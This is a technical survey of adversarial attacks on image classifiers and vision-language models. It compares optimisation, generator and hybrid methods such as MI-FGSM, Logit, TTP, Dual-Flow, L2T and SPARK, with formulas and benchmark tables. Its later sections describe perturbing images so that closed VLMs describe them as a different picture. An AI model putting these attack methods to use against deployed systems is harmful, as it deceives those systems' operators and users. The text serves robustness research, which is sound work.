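# Adversarial attacks that combine a generative model with per-image optimisation

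## Background on transfer attacks and what makes an attack hybrid

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For an image classifier, the alteration is called a perturbation. It is a pattern of small changes to pixel values, often too small for a person to notice. Researchers make such images largely to measure robustness. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) describes them as a way to find a model's weaknesses before anyone deploys it.

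Most attacks are either optimisation-based or generator-based. An optimisation-based attack computes each perturbation by repeated gradient steps and uses no generative model. A generator-based attack trains a neural network beforehand, which then produces perturbations using only forward passes. Hybrid attacks use a generative model and still run an optimisation on every image, so they need computation for both. In return, they may achieve a higher success rate, take fewer gradient steps, or produce perturbations that transfer better to models the attacker has never inspected.

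### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker knows and may do. In the white-box case, the attacker can read the weights of the model under attack and compute gradients through it; in the black-box case, the attacker can do neither. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which systematises 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, divides the black-box case further by whether the attacker may query the model and adjust to its replies. In a transfer attack, the attacker sends no queries, but makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model that is open to full inspection and then submits the finished image to the black-box victim model. Transferability is the degree to which this works. Dong and colleagues attribute it to the tendency of different networks to have similar decision boundaries around a given image.

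The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the original image $x$, subject to $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. A common setting is 16/255, which is 16 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 6% of the range.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is much harder because it must produce one chosen wrong answer. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of the 999 wrong classes. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so the attacker has no fixed list of classes from which to choose a target. The target is usually a second picture instead. In *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the attacker tries to make the VLM describe the first picture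 as though it were the second, and a separate language model judges how closely the two captions agree.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the victim makes the intended error, but papers differ in which inputs they include in the denominator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a closely related "fooling rate" that counts only images that already fool the surrogate. If 500 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate and 200 of those also fool the victim, the fooling rate is 40%, although the attack succeeded on only 20% of all the images. A victim's ordinary mistakes could also be counted as attack successes, so Dong and colleagues used 1,000 photographs that all their models classified correctly before the attack.

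### Optimisation on a surrogate

The basic attack treats the pixels as the thing to train. Let $f$ be the surrogate, $y$ the correct label and $J$ the loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's answer moves away from $y$. Each round computes the gradient of $J$ with respect to the pixels, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y))\big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

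The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ keeps every pixel within $\epsilon$ of its original value. With a budget of 16 levels and ten steps, $\alpha$ is typically 1.6 levels. For a targeted attack, the chosen wrong label replaces $y$ and a minus sign replaces the plus, so the loop lowers the loss. A single step of size $\epsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and the loop above is its iterative version, I-FGSM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget.

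Dong and colleagues added momentum. Their attack, MI-FGSM, steps along the sign of a running sum of gradients:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x J(f(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big).$$

The division puts gradients from different steps on the same scale. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At 0 the attack reduces to I-FGSM, and at 1 every earlier gradient counts as much as the latest. To compare the three attacks, they made untargeted adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tested them on three other networks. The budget was 16 levels, and both iterative methods ran for ten steps.

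| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.3% | 28.2% | 26.2% | 25.3% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 22.8% | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 48.8% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

Running a plain iterative attack for ten steps instead of one takes its success on the surrogate from decent to perfect but lowers it on other networks. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of steps from one to ten, the success of I-FGSM on unseen networks fell gradually, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high. They call this overfitting, and the analogy is close. The adversarial image corresponds to a model's parameters, the surrogate to the training data, and the victim to the test set. Decision boundaries are similar between networks but not identical, so a greedy attack easily settles on an image that fools only the surrogate.

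As this would predict, the usual remedies for overfitting help. Using more surrogates is like using more training data, and momentum improves transfer further. When Inception v3 was the unseen victim, an attack on three other networks at once, with their raw output scores averaged, fooled it on 87.9% of images with momentum and 72.1% without. Part of the gain from momentum may come from larger perturbations, as Dong and colleagues note. Momentum keeps the update direction steadier, so more pixels end up near the limit $\epsilon$ instead of moving back and forth, and the overall perturbation is larger for the same $\epsilon$.

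Running many steps does not by itself reduce transferability either. According to Gu and colleagues, Zhao and co-workers found in 2021 that even I-FGSM reaches high targeted transferability if it runs long enough and uses a simple measure against overfitting. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, accordingly give untargeted attacks 10 steps in their benchmark and targeted attacks 300. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass through one or more surrogates, and a trained generator is meant to avoid this repeated computation.

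### Perturbation generators and amortisation

A perturbation generator is a network $G_\theta$ that takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. Its training objective, in the form that Gu and colleagues give, is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, J\big(f(x + G_\theta(x)),\, y\big),$$

or, for a targeted attack, the minimum of the same expression with the chosen label in place of $y$. The loss can be the same as in the gradient loop. What changes is the variable: training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ so that the perturbations work on average over many images, where the loop adjusts the pixels of a single one.

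An early version, *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), passes an image through the generator, scales the output down if it exceeds the budget, adds it to the image and clips the sum to valid pixel values. A classifier then evaluates the result, and its gradient is used to update the generator's weights. After training, the generator can produce perturbations in milliseconds without the classifier.

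Training a generator once so that each later image takes little computation is called amortisation. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, explains that the word means spreading out costs and came into optimisation from statistical inference. Shahgir and colleagues give figures for SPARK, their generator for attacks on VLMs. One pass takes 0.161 trillion floating-point operations (TFLOPs), including the encoding of the target picture. A strong gradient attack on the same surrogates takes 57.0 TFLOPs for 300 steps, or 0.19 per step. One generator pass therefore takes about as much computation as one gradient step, and roughly 350 times less than the full attack on each image.

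That figure excludes training. The generator saves nearly all of the 57 TFLOPs per image, so a training run that uses as much compute as optimising 10,000 images breaks even after about 10,030. Someone perturbing a large photo collection reaches that number quickly, but a robustness study that needs only 1,000 test images may never save compute unless another group has already trained and released the generator.

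A generator used alone needs little computation, but it can be expected to produce weaker attacks. In a tutorial, Amos observes that a model that predicts solutions directly tends to work best when the solution has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a perturbation for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Where direct prediction fails, Amos suggests giving the method access to the objective again and letting it iterate. Doing this for adversarial examples is one way to build a hybrid attack.

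### Latent spaces and diffusion models

Many hybrids borrow a generative model trained only to produce ordinary pictures. The simplest to describe is the autoencoder, a pair of networks. The encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, called the latent, and the decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the latent into an image $\mathcal{D}(z)$ that closely resembles $x$. The space of all such arrays is the latent space. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) shrinks the height and width by a common factor; with a factor of 8 and four channels, a 512 by 512 colour image goes from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The compression drops fine detail that people barely perceive and keeps most of what the picture depicts. A small move in latent space therefore tends to change texture or colour coherently,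 whereas a small move in pixel space can just add speckle. However, the attacker loses some control, because the decoded image differs a little from the original even before the attack, and no limit on $z$ corresponds exactly to the per-pixel budget $\epsilon$. The attack must either clip the decoded image afterwards or do without the budget.

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to remove noise. The noising process mixes an image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\eta$ in proportions that depend on a step number $t$:

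$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \eta.$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the final $x_T$ is almost pure noise. In training, a network $\eta_\theta(x_t, t)$ receives the noisy image and predicts the noise in it, and the loss is the squared error of that prediction. Rombach and colleagues do all this on latents instead of pixels, which makes it far cheaper. Generation runs the other way, from noise to picture. Each denoising step uses the predicted noise to estimate the clean image, $\hat x_0 = (x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta_\theta(x_t,t))/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, and then mixes a smaller dose of the same noise back in:

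$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\eta_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) is a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, so the starting noise alone determines the picture. This makes it possible to run the steps backwards from a real photograph, which is called inversion, and get a noise latent that denoises to nearly the same photograph. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes the reconstruction as very accurate. It is not exact because the backward step from $x_{t-1}$ to $x_t$ requires the noise prediction at $x_t$, which is not available yet, so the usual procedure substitutes the prediction at $x_{t-1}$. Inversion gives an attacker a latent that represents one particular photograph, which the attacker can alter with gradient steps before the model denoises it.

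### Where the two halves meet

A hybrid attack uses a generative model and also optimises for each image at attack time, after any training is over. Optimising here means evaluating the attack's objective on the given image and changing something based on the result. The change is usually guided by a surrogate model's gradient, but it can also be guided by the victim model's outputs when queried.

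Amos draws a similar distinction between fully amortised models, which map a problem straight to a solution without access to the objective, and semi-amortised models, which use the objective, typically over several iterations, either on the solution itself or in a latent space. Hybrids with a purpose-built generator fit the second description well. Those that use an off-the-shelf diffusion model fit it less well, because that model was never trained on attacks. It has learned how natural images look, and whether that helps against an unseen victim model is a separate question from whether amortisation helps.

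The generative model can be used at several points in the optimisation. In a warm start, the generator outputs a perturbation, and the ordinary pixel loop begins from it instead of from zero or random noise. SPARK works this way when a gradient attack follows it. The loop itself is unchanged, so enough steps from a random start might get equally far.

The model can also define the space that the attack searches. The loop then updates a latent,

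$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \alpha\, \nabla_z J\big(f(\mathcal{D}(z_t)),\, y\big),$$

and every candidate image comes out of the decoder. This rules out a great many perturbations. It helps if most of those were peculiar to the surrogate, and it hurts if the decoder cannot express the strong ones. The latent may belong to an autoencoder, to a purpose-built perturbation generator or to a diffusion model, as in DiffAttack.

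Other attacks change how the generator works. They can apply a surrogate's gradient between denoising steps to steer sampling towards an image that the surrogate misclassifies. They can also optimise the generator's weights $\theta$, in effect retraining the network for a single image.

Finally, the generative model can sit between the image and the surrogate. The attack again optimises a pixel perturbation, but it computes the gradient through both models, $\nabla_\delta J(f(P(x+\delta)), y)$, where $P$ is typically a diffusion purifier. Purification is a defence that cleans an input with a denoising or generative model before classification. An attack that differentiates through it looks for perturbations that survive the cleaning.

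These arrangements require very different amounts of computation. A warm start runs the generator only once, before the per-image optimisation. The other forms run the generative model at every step, so each step takes more computation than a step of the plain attack. Such a hybrid can save computation only if it needs far fewer steps. Otherwise, it is worth using only if its images transfer better or look more natural.

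Running a generator for several forward passes is not per-image optimisation. SPARK applies the same small network up to six times, and each pass corrects the perturbation left by the previous one. The passes use a correction rule fixed during training and, unlike steps in a gradient loop, compute no loss and take no gradient through a surrogate. SPARK alone is therefore a generator-based attack, and it becomes part of a hybrid only when gradient steps follow. Similarly, fifty steps of diffusion denoising involve no optimisation in this sense unless an attack objective is added.

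The literature has no settled name for these methods. Suya and colleagues use "hybrid attacks" for attacks that combine surrogate models with queries to the victim, with or without a generative model. Surveys often classify the hybrids discussed here as generation-based attacks. Wang and colleagues define that category as training a generator to craft adversarial examples directly, but they include DiffAttack, which uses a pretrained generative model and optimises a latent for each image. Shahgir and colleagues list AdvDiffVLM, a diffusion-based attack on VLMs, among the generator-based methods, while noting that it still needs surrogate gradients to guide the generation.

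This classification affects how much computation readers expect an attack to need. Gu and colleagues say in their survey that generation-based attacks need a single forward pass at attack time. That is true of the network that Poursaeed and colleagues trained but not of DiffAttack, which the survey puts in the same category.

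## Optimisation alone and generators alone

A hybrid attack must beat two baselines, optimisation alone and a generator alone, and researchers report conflicting results on which is stronger. In a 2025 comparison, a generator made unseen models give the attacker's chosen wrong answer more than twenty times as often as a well-known optimisation attack did. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, an optimisation attack outperformed every generator they tested. The disagreement is mostly about targeted attacks and goes back to 2021.

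### The 2021 exchange over targeted transfer

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, introduced a generator-based attack called TTP. Earlier attacks, they argued, rely on the surrogate's class boundaries, which differ from one network to the next. A TTP generator instead learns to make the surrogate respond to perturbed photographs as it responds to real photographs of the target class. Its main loss is

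$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) + D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P'),$$

where $P'$ stands for the surrogate's outputs on perturbed images and $Q$ for its outputs on target-class photographs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Training applies the same loss to rotated, cropped and recoloured copies of the images, and a further term matches the pattern of similarities within a batch. Each target class needs its own generator, which trains for 20 passes over 50,000 photographs.

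Naseer and colleagues reported that their method, TTP, achieved targeted transfer 16 times better than iterative attacks, but this figure comes from one pair of networks. With VGG-19, a weak surrogate, TTP fooled a WideResNet on 32.63% of images, while Po+Trip, the best iterative attack in that comparison, fooled it on 2.01%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the scores on the same WideResNet were 78.25% and 15.10%, a factor of about five. The 2017 generator of Poursaeed and colleagues scored 61.82% with this second pair, so much of TTP's lead over Po+Trip was already possible before TTP.

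The iterative attacks in this comparison ran at their default settings. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, argue that such defaults stop targeted attacks far too early. Untargeted attacks converge within a few steps, and researchers had applied the same limit of 20 steps or fewer to targeted attacks, which converge much more slowly.

The usual loss also gets in the way of a long run. Let $z_t$ be the surrogate's raw score, or logit, for the target class, and $p_t$ the probability it assigns to that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

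$$\frac{\partial L_{CE}}{\partial z_t} = -1 + p_t.$$

As the surrogate's probability for the target class, $p_t$, approaches 1, the gradient vanishes, so further steps change little. The Logit attack of Zhao and colleagues uses $L = -z_t$, whose gradient with respect to $z_t$ is always $-1$, so it keeps strengthening the target class long after the surrogate starts predicting that class. The attack also resizes and pads the image at random before each gradient computation. This step alone produced substantial targeted transfer, whereas momentum alone made little difference.

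Their results from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, with a budget of 16 levels, show how much depends on the stopping point:

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Po+Trip | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The three losses appear equally good after 20 steps but are 30 points apart after 300. Naseer and colleagues measured 19.43% for Po+Trip on the same pair of architectures, much closer to the 20-step score than to the 300-step one. Stopping early can also reverse a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several surrogates at once, Po+Trip scored higher than cross-entropy after 20 steps (56.8% against 51.6%) but lower after 100 (84.4% against 87.7%).

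They then ran Logit against TTP directly, using ten target classes as Naseer and colleagues had done. Both attacks had access to the same ResNet-50, or to the same four ResNets:

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
| 16 levels | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
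| 8 levels | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 levels | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

TTP is a few points ahead with one surrogate and the larger budget of 16 levels. In every other setting, Logit either ties or wins, by as much as 29 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that TTP depends on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class into the image, and that a small budget leaves too little room for them. Their abstract describes Logit as better than the "resource-intensive state of the art", which is somewhat generous given TTP's lead with one surrogate at 16 levels. But the earlier gap of a factor of 16, or even five, has clearly disappeared.

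Zhao and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in December 2020, three months before TTP appeared, so it did not begin as a rebuttal of TTP. They must have added the comparison with TTP later.

Logit took about three seconds per image on a 2016-era graphics card, or 50 minutes for 1,000 images. Training a TTP generator runs 50,000 images and their altered copies through the surrogate 20 times each, for a total of two million passes. At 300 steps per image, Logit could attack about 6,700 images with that many passes, so for a single target class, the generator takes less computation only when there are more than roughly that many images to attack.

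When the surrogate is weak, however, the generator still does much better than even a converged optimisation. From VGG-16, Logit reached 11.2% on ResNet-50 and 13.2% on DenseNet-121 after 300 steps. From the closely related VGG-19, TTP reached 45.9% and 45.8%. The image sets and target classes differ, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of more than 30 points. Logit did even worse from Inception-v3, reaching between 2.9% and 5.3% on three other networks.

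Optimisation attacks have improved a good deal since 2021, so Logit with 300 steps, a fair baseline then, is now dated. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tunes a finished perturbation. For a plain cross-entropy attack transferred from DenseNet-121 to VGG-16, this raised the success rate from 11.3% to 50.3%. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) tries to place the target class in many local regions of the image. Added to Logit, it raised the average success rate on three transformer-based victim models from 8.2% to 18.3% with one of its surrogates.

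### One generator for many target classes

TTP needs a new generator for each target class, which is a serious practical limit on ImageNet, whereas an optimisation attack only needs a different label in its loss. Multi-target generators remove this limit by taking the target class as an input. *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, by Fang, Kong and colleagues, introduces one called CGNC. Its predecessor, C-GSP, received the class as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1, which carries no information about what the class looks like. CGNC instead receives an encoding of the phrase "a photo of a" plus the class name, produced by CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The decoder uses this encoding through cross-attention layers as it generates the perturbation.

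Fang and colleagues can also specialise the trained network to one class by continuing training with a fixed phrase. This alone sometimes lowered the success rate, because the perturbation concentrated in one part of the image. They fixed this by blanking out random square patches of the perturbation during training, which forces the generator to spread it out.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Flow*, replaced the purpose-built network with Stable Diffusion, a pretrained latent diffusion model. Dual-Flow is the strongest pure generator in these comparisons. It first moves the image part of the way towards noise, much like the DDIM inversion described earlier, and then brings it back with an altered copy of the model that steers it towards the target class. Both directions use a velocity function, a network that gives the direction in which the image should move at time $t$:

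$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\phi(x_t, t), \qquad x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c).$$

The outward velocity $v_\phi$ is the unchanged pretrained model, run without a text prompt. The return velocity $v_\theta$ starts as a copy and receives the target class $c$ as a CLIP-encoded phrase. Chen and colleagues fine-tune it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The attack moves the image a quarter of the way to noise in six steps and back in another six. A final clip brings every pixel back within the perturbation budget.

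A Dual-Flow attack takes twelve evaluations of the diffusion network and uses no surrogate gradient, so the method counts as generator-based. However, the diffusion network is far larger than a TTP generator.

The surrogate enters only during training. For each photograph and a randomly drawn target class, the model runs the outward flow and begins the return. At every return step it jumps ahead to an estimate of the finished image,

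$$\hat x_0 = x_t - t\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c),$$

clips the estimate to the budget and passes it to the surrogate. The surrogate's cross-entropy loss then updates the added weights, and pixels outside the budget do not contribute. The next step continues from wherever the model's own previous step led. Chen and colleagues call this cascading training. They prove that, for small enough steps and smooth functions, an update made at one step does not raise the loss at the next.

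This helps in practice because training and attack pass through the same kind of intermediate images. To test whether this matters, Chen and colleagues trained a variant on photographs with random noise added, as in ordinary diffusion training. Its average success rate on unseen models was 33.00% with a deterministic sampler and 14.86% with a random one, compared with 70.76% for Dual-Flow. A variant that kept the cascade but started it from added noise reached at most 46.04%. Penalising the return path for deviating from the original flow lowered the success rate to 56.10%. All these variants start from the same pretrained model, so much of Dual-Flow's strength seems to come from its training.

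Their main test covers eight target classes with a budget of 16 levels. The scores below are averages over the six networks other than the surrogate, and over six separately trained robust models:

| Attack | Kind | Unseen models, from Inception-v3 | Unseen models, from ResNet-152 | Robust models, from Inception-v3 | Robust models, from ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Optimisation | 0.48% | 0.38% | 0.23% | 0.96% |
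| Logit | Optimisation | 3.18% | 9.87% | 1.09% | 5.34% |
| SU | Optimisation | 4.26% | 12.80% | 1.35% | 6.82% |
| C-GSP | Generator | 51.08% | 47.03% | 24.28% | 36.02% |
| CGNC | Generator | 52.80% | 58.40% | 28.60% | 51.06% |
| Dual-Flow | Generator | 73.96% | 70.76% | 62.28% | 66.94% |

SU, from *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022), optimises the whole image and a random crop together so that the surrogate classifies both as the target class. On Inception-v3, the surrogate, Logit succeeded on 99.60% of images and Dual-Flow on 90.08%. The optimisation attacks therefore work on the surrogate but almost always fail on other models.

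Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for why their images transfer. They rescaled the perturbations to the full pixel range and ran classifiers on them without the original photographs. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ResNet-152 classified 74.55% of Dual-Flow's perturbations as the target class, compared with 10.56% of CGNC's. A pattern that many networks classify as the target depends less on the peculiarities of any one network. Zhao and colleagues also saw target-class features in Logit's perturbations when they removed the perturbation budget, so these features are not unique to generators.

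Dual-Flow's results on six robust models are impressive, but Chen and colleagues did not test it on networks trained against multi-step attacks. Four of the six are ResNet-50 networks trained on stylised or heavily augmented pictures, which is not specifically a defence against adversarial examples. The other two were trained on adversarial examples, but of the early kind made in a single step, and Dual-Flow reached about 55% against them from Inception-v3. Naseer and colleagues had tested TTP on ResNet-50 networks trained against multi-step attacks. It reached only 4.63% when that training had used a budget of half a level, and 0.56% when the budget was one level.

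Dual-Flow's reported average of 76.12% on unseen models is too high in the test that fine-tuned it separately for each class, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. Its scores on the six unseen models average 73.20%, and the reported figure matches only if the surrogate's own score is included. The fine-tuned CGNC scored 68.84% in the same test, so Dual-Flow's lead is about four points rather than about seven.

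### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested many published attacks in one framework, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 16/255, and 10 steps for untargeted attacks or 300 for targeted ones. The surrogate is ResNet-50 unless they say otherwise. They tested each attack on four convolutional networks, four transformer-based networks and five defences, and the benchmark's average covers all 13. In the selection below, the last column is recalculated from the individual scores and excludes ResNet-50 and the defences.

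| Goal | Attack | Kind | Average, all 13 | Average, seven other undefended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | I-FGSM | Optimisation | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Untargeted | GRA | Optimisation | 67.9% | 71.7% |
| Untargeted | LTP | Generator | 75.07% | 87.5% |
| Untargeted | DRA | Optimisation | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| Untargeted | OPS | Optimisation | 91.2% | 96.5% |
| Targeted | Logit | Optimisation | 14.8% | 14.6% |
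| Targeted | TTP | Generator | 29.9% | 36.6% |
| Targeted | Everywhere | Optimisation | 41.3% | 54.0% |
| Targeted | M3D | Generator | 46.8% | 61.9% |
| Targeted | L2T | Optimisation | 56.6% | 77.6% |

For untargeted attacks, both optimisation alone and generators alone can work very well. GRA averages gradients from several points around the current image, and this alone makes it far more effective than I-FGSM. DRA first fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images more closely, then runs an ordinary attack on it. Some optimisation-only attacks therefore need training beforehand, as generators do.

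Nakka and Salzmann, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, trained the LTP generator to push the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image away from those for the original. LTP trails DRA by eleven points in the full average, but by less than one on the seven undefended models. Nearly all of the gap comes from the defences, on which DRA averages 82.3% and LTP 52.7%.

L2T is by far the strongest of the targeted attacks. At each step it learns which combination of image transformations to apply before computing the gradient, so that the perturbation has to work under many of them. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2024), its success rate rose more slowly after about 30 steps. Using more transformed samples also helped, but they add computation, so 300 steps of L2T can require several times as much computation as 300 steps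 of Logit.

M3D is the best generator in the targeted part. Its generator trains against two surrogate classifiers and learns to avoid perturbations on which they disagree, since these are unlikely to work on a third. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced M3D, compares it with TTP on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. Both generators had trained on ResNet-50. Across 100 images per target, the service returned the target or a similar label for 24% of M3D's images and none of TTP's when the target was a grey owl. When the target was a bulldog, and plain "dog" also counted, the rates were 61% for M3D and 25% for TTP. The averages over all five target classes were 38.4% and 11.8%. Zhao and colleagues had measured 18% for Logit on the same service, but with four surrogates and different targets, so that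 figure is not directly comparable.

Four of the five defences stop nearly all targeted attacks in the benchmark. L2T and M3D both score 0.2% against the adversarially trained network and at most 3.5% against randomised smoothing or the two purifiers. OPS is an exception, scoring 36% to 49% against these defences but only 19.7% against an undefended VGG-16. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this result, and they describe all the targeted attacks in that group as having limited effect on defences. The OPS measurement needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

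### Why the results point in different directions

No test compares Dual-Flow with L2T. Chen and colleagues compared Dual-Flow with Logit, SU and older optimisation attacks, but not with L2T. Wang and colleagues tested TTP, M3D and one other targeted generator, but not CGNC or Dual-Flow. It is therefore still unclear whether the best generator is stronger than the best optimisation attack.

TTP appears in both sources, which allows a rough comparison between them. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, TTP reached 62.03% on Inception-v3 and Dual-Flow reached 69.58%. In the benchmark, TTP reached 32.8% on Inception-v3 and L2T reached 79.4%. This suggests that L2T could do at least as well as Dual-Flow when a ResNet is the surrogate, but the two sets of tests differ in too many other ways for a firm conclusion.

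The choice of surrogate matters just as much. Logit scores only 3.18% from Inception-v3, and Zhao and colleagues got nearly the same with 300 steps, so the low score reflects a poor surrogate for that attack rather than a carelessly run baseline. Generators appear to suffer much less from using Inception-v3, so reporting only results from that surrogate makes them look overwhelmingly better. Neither source shows whether L2T's transformations would close the gap in targeted attacks from Inception-v3.

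With ResNets, the Logit scores are harder to reconcile. Using ResNet-50 and 300 steps, Zhao and colleagues fooled VGG-16 on 62.7% of images, while Wang and colleagues fooled it on 22.8%. Chen and colleagues measured 9.2% from ResNet-152 and do not give the number of steps. In the benchmark, Logit fooled its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time, although a converged targeted attack with this budget should be close to 100%. The network's weights may be the reason. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer public ResNet weights, which were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than those available in 2021. Whatever the cause, their 14.8% probably understates how well the Logit loss can perform with a surrogate that suits it.

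It is unclear which network the benchmark's generators were trained on. Wang and colleagues name ResNet-50 as the surrogate for most of their results, but not for the generators' results. TTP scored 71.1% on ResNet-50 in the benchmark, while Naseer and colleagues measured 97.02% on the ResNet-50 that their generator had trained against. The benchmark may have used generators trained on another network or on the older weights. ResNet-50 would then be an unseen model for TTP but a known one for L2T. Even without ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on which most of the generators score at or near their best, L2T still leads, averaging 77.1% to M3D's 57.3%.

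The averages include the surrogate, which rewards an attack for success on a model it has already seen. They also include defences that stop nearly everything, which compresses the differences between attacks. L2T leads M3D by ten points in the benchmark's average, but by 16 on the seven undefended models. In the untargeted results, a model's ordinary mistakes may also count as successes. Most attacks, weak or strong, score between 38% and 50% against the adversarially trained network, and plain I-FGSM gets 39.7%. The likely explanation is that this network already misclassifies well over a third of the clean photographs.

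Success also varies with the target class. When Naseer and colleagues tested TTP's images from ResNet-50 on VGG-16, success ranged from 56.7% for the grey owl to 94.9% for the hippopotamus. An average over eight or ten classes therefore depends noticeably on which classes the researchers picked. Optimisation also succeeds less often with unlikely targets. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, Logit's success fell from 83.8% when the target was the class the model ranked second for the original image to 52.8% when it was the class ranked last of 1,000.

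Wang and colleagues warn that direct comparisons across categories "may be misleading" because the methods are not mutually exclusive. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and studying how well methods from different categories work together. They also ask researchers to report how much computation each attack uses, which their own tables omit, and to save adversarial images as PNG or JPG files before testing, since rounding to whole pixel values can change the result.

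*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) divides the logits by 5 inside the cross-entropy loss, which keeps the target probability away from 1 and so preserves the gradient during a long optimisation. Training TTP's generator with the same change raised its average success rate to 91.98%. Some of the reported gap between generators and optimisation attacks may therefore come from differences in the loss, even though both could have used the same one.

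## SPARK, a generator that supplies the starting point

Most comparisons of optimisation with generators mix different surrogates, step counts and target classes. Shahgir and colleagues removed most of these differences when they tested SPARK in November 2026. They ran three gradient attacks, the SPARK generator alone, and SPARK followed by each attack, using the same image pairs, surrogates, victims and judge. On familiar image classes, the strongest gradient attack succeeded on 61.6% of pairs, SPARK alone on 53.4%, and SPARK followed by that attack on 69.0%.

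### The gradient attacks that follow SPARK

All three attacks work on vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into lists of numbers for a VLM's language model to use. Given a source photograph $x_s$, a target picture $x_t$ and $M$ surrogate encoders $E_i$, the basic problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{sim}\big(E_i(x_s+\delta),\, E_i(x_t)\big),$$

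where $\mathrm{sim}$ is usually the cosine similarity between two encodings. If several open encoders give the altered photograph and the target similar encodings, the encoder inside a closed VLM may do the same.

M-Attack-V2 mainly steadies the gradients of its predecessor, M-Attack, which matches one random crop of the source with one random crop of the target at each step. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that successive gradients in M-Attack are almost unrelated, even when the crops share most of their pixels. They attribute this partly to the encoders, which cut an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a small shift of the crop changes the content of every patch. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradient over ten source crops per step and adds two pictures similar to the target as extra references. It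 did better with 100 steps than M-Attack did with 500, but each step takes a lot of compute. On the encoders that Shahgir and colleagues used, 300 steps of M-Attack-V2 take 1,366 TFLOPs.

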